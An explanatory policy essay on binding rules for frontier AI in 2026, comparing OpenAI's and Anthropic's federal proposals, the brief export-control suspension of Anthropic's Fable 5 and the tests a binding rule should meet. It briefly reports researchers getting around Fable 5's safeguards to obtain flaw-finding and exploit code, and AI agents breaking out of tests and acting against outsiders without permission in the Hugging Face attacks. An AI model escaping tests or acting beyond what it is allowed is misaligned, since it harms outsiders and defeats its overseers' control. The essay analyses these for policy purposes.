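The model's hacking skill also arrived suddenly. It came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, without specific training in hacking. A month earlier, Anthropic's researchers had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A legislature relying on that assessment would have been using outdated information within weeks.

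### Two companies' proposals

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal law in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, would require CAISI, the government's testing center, to evaluate the most capable models before release. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), released eight days later, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

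| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | The developer, then an independent evaluator who publishes a review | CAISI, plus private assessors that it certifies |
| When | Regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment | Before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and equipment |
| Power to stop a release | One option lets an agency seek fines, block further models or restrict released ones | None; the developer publishes the findings and its response |
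| If the evaluation is late | Under that option, a missing evaluation is a violation | The developer may release the model without penalty |
| State laws | Remain unless federal law is at least as strong | Federal law replaces those on the same risks |

Anthropic's framework is less strict than Amodei's essay. It presents the blocking power as one of several options and says governments could begin with something lighter. It also doesn't clearly require the outside evaluator to finish before a launch, so customers could use a model for months before anyone independent had reviewed it. It would improve on the state laws by requiring developers to report stolen model weights even if nobody had been hurt.

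OpenAI's plan has a more obvious weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy group, published a line-by-line commentary on the plan under the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In it, Khan (2026) finds that the plan's least specified parts are the ones everything else relies on: the measurement methods, the thresholds and the assessors. For example, OpenAI wants CAISI to track whether AI is speeding up its own development, but admits that policymakers have no reliable way to measure this. The plan also never defines "severe risk", although its evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions all use the idea.

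Definitions like these can take years. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and Khan notes that four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition. If Congress cancelled the state AI laws and CAISI then needed several years to develop its tests, the country would have no working rules in the meantime.

The deadline makes this worse because a developer could release its model if CAISI ran out of time, so the requirement would be weakest when the agency had the most work. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. She also questions whether a private industry of assessors is needed for only about five frontier developers, since government staff could do the work.

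Some of this criticism applies to Anthropic too. Its framework gives exact figures for who is covered, but there is no agreed test for a key finding under the blocking option, that a model poses a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Anthropic acknowledges that there isn't yet a mature group of independent evaluators.

### What the companies stand to gain

Both companies have money at stake. OpenAI's plan would free it from overlapping state laws and let the developer make the final decision on every release. The plan would also put a civilian agency in charge, whereas the White House had given the job to the National Security Agency (SiliconANGLE, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, 2026).

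Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, after a funding round in May that valued it at $965 billion. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the possibility that the government could switch off the company's models as a risk to those plans. A law with fixed grounds for intervention and a right to go to court would reduce that risk. Warnings about how powerful a model is can also help sell it.

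Critics often object that such rules protect the companies that are already ahead. Khan compares the audits and evaluations OpenAI proposes to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it becomes a serious competitor. How much they would burden a startup depends on the threshold and on who pays, and OpenAI specifies neither. The objection is weaker against Anthropic's version, which exempts companies that earn less than $500 million from AI and spend less than $1 billion on research.

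Leading companies could gain a more lasting advantage by helping to design the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with developers, using measurements they supply. Tests designed this way could suit the leading companies' products and miss what a newcomer does differently. Government needs the companies' help because they employ most of the experts, but Khan recommends that it publish the methods, have others validate them and keep the final say. This seems a better response to commercial bias than ignoring proposals from anyone with something to gain, which would exclude nearly everyone who has built a frontier model.

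### What the government did with a warning

A week after OpenAI published its plan, the government had to decide what to do about a real model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had filters that sent risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

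Mondaq's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The order came after Amazon researchers got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code.

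The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so most of the public account comes from the company it restricted. Officials may have known something they didn't share. But Moussouris, a security expert who said Anthropic wasn't paying her, also thought the model had worked as intended, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes.

The controls ended on June 30, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about safeguard failures and computing power for research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says the Commerce Department lifted the controls after the company agreed to security commitments.

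The order showed that a binding power can change a company's behavior quickly, and a supporter could point out that it got results in under three weeks, much faster than any legislation. The order also cut off cybersecurity defenders along with everyone else, and the evidence made public so far doesn't show that Fable 5 gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere.

More monitoring probably wouldn't have prevented this. Anthropic says that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Officials had access to the model and a report on a specific weakness, but Anthropic notes that there was no agreed standard for when governments should act. With several partners, the company has since proposed scoring such weaknesses on four questions:

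- How much more can an attacker do than with existing tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does the technique work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone else find it?

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two questions. Anthropic had an interest in choosing questions that made its case look minor, but comparing a model with existing tools is still reasonable. Without that comparison, a government could withdraw a new model for something people can already do with an older one.

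### The argument over capability limits

By autumn both companies had slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. On November 30, Amodei called for laws that would affect the pace of AI development. InfoCom reports that a few hours later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed their own limits on superintelligence.

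OpenAI's request for limits that depend on safeguards went somewhat further than its June proposal for a government evaluator with no power to stop a release. It gave a competitive reason for the change, saying that its September pause had been costly and that it couldn't tell whether its rivals were taking similar precautions, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

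The proposal relied partly on perplexity, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation of "model IQ". Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December that developers could easily game perplexity because it misses what reinforcement learning adds. He offered to work with OpenAI on alternatives.

In the exchange, the two companies largely agreed on the goal, had the expertise, and shared an interest in stopping their rivals from cutting corners, but they still had no agreed measure. If a legislature had adopted the first plausible number, it would now be enforcing a limit that many highly capable models could pass.

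### Four tests for a binding rule

These cases suggest four things to ask before replacing a reporting duty with a binding rule:

- **Demonstrated capability.** Has a model done the dangerous thing, or something close to it, under realistic conditions?
- **Reliable test.** Can someone outside the company tell which models are dangerous?
- **Known remedy.** Is there something the developer or government can do that reduces the danger?
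- **Cost of being a year late.** How much harm could happen in the meantime, and could anyone undo it?

A government that insisted on a clear yes to the first three questions would usually act too late. In June 2026, Amodei worried that governments' early actions were at least a year behind the technology. If he was right, governments should have taken those actions by mid-2025, about ten months before Anthropic announced the model that he says proved the danger. In mid-2025, Anthropic itself was still recommending transparency laws.

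Anthropic had already used a lower standard of evidence inside the company. In May 2025, it turned on stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons for its most advanced new model. Anthropic said it did this although it hadn't yet determined that the protections were necessary, partly to be ready and partly to start improving them. It had protections available, and introducing them too late could have been disastrous.

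The four considerations therefore trade off against each other. Suppose that a rule costs society *C* a year, and that a disaster costing *H* has probability *p* of happening during that year without it. The test catches a share *s* of dangerous models, and the remedy works on a share *r* of those. The rule is worth having now if

*p* > *C* / (*s* × *r* × *H*).

Suppose the rule costs $2 billion and the disaster would cost $500 billion, both invented figures. If the test catches 80% of dangerous models and the remedy works half the time, the rule pays for itself when *p* is above 1%. With a poor test that catches only 10%, *p* has to be above 8%. But if the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the rule pays for itself even with the poor test when *p* is above 0.4%.

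A demonstration like the Firefox result matters because it gives people a reason to raise *p*. The formula leaves out the danger that a government may relax because of a passing result on a poor test.

Here is how the four risks looked in December 2026:

| Risk | Demonstrated capability | Reliable test | Known remedy | Cost of being a year late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Good for hacking skill, poor for safeguards | Partly | High |
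| Biological weapons | Less clearly than for cyber | Partly; good trials are slow and expensive | Partly | Very high |
| Loss of control | In limited incidents | No | Partly | Possibly irreversible |
| Automated AI research | Partly | No | No agreed remedy except slowing down | Grows as research speeds up |

### Cyberattacks

The case for binding rules is strongest for AI models' cyber capabilities, because an evaluator can test whether an exploit works without trusting the developer. Restricting access to these models also gives defenders time to fix their software before attackers get the same tools.

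Software maintainers need a lot of time to fix vulnerabilities. As of November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to them and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. Downloadable models were only four to seven months behind closed ones on the British institute's cyber tests. If a rule came a year after a new hacking skill appeared, anyone might therefore already be able to download a model with that skill.

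The evidence supports mandatory testing before release and a power to delay general access to a model that performs like Mythos Preview. It doesn't yet support recalling a model whenever someone finds a hole in its safeguards. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent all such holes, so this recall standard could stop almost every release.

### Biological weapons

Amodei wrote in June that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks, a weaker claim than he makes about hacking. Developers can't safely demonstrate the danger by letting a model help someone make a real weapon, and harmless simulations leave room for doubt. AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* says Anthropic has had continuing trouble telling when its models cross risk thresholds.

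But waiting for proof comparable to the Firefox result would be a mistake. Amodei notes that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology, and a released germ can spread on its own. Usable safeguards also exist. Fable 5 launched with a very broad filter on biology questions, which also blocked some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while the company refined the filter.

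A reasonable rule would require strong filters unless a developer can show that its model gives attackers little help. Anthropic also recommends requiring DNA synthesis companies to check what customers order. These checks could stop some attacks whichever model the attacker used, and they don't depend on measuring AI capabilities correctly.

### Loss of control

The summer's attacks on Hugging Face and other companies showed that AI agents can break out of a test and act against outsiders without permission. The attacks didn't show whether an agent could keep running for long while people tried to shut it down, and there is no accepted test for that ability.

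A law that blocked models above some loss-of-control score would therefore have very little evidence to support it. Governments can still require precautions that don't depend on a score, such as isolating dangerous tests from the internet, monitoring internal agents and being able to stop them quickly. These precautions would have reduced the danger from agents like those in the Hugging Face case. Anthropic says that wider preparations, including ways to detect and contain an AI system that has escaped its developer, are still less mature than those for cyber and biology.

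### Automated AI research

The risk that AI speeds up AI research beyond human control does worst on the first three tests, and getting it wrong may do the most harm. AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research, but nobody outside them can tell how close they are to that point. Blocking a public release wouldn't help much, because the developer could still use the model internally to build the next one.

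The first binding rule here should require developers to report standard figures on their use of AI in research and let outsiders check them. OpenAI and Anthropic both propose some version of this, and the FRONTIER Act's audits could include it. A rule that slows the research itself would need a trigger that no one has agreed on yet, and a year's delay in choosing one would do more harm the faster the research was going.
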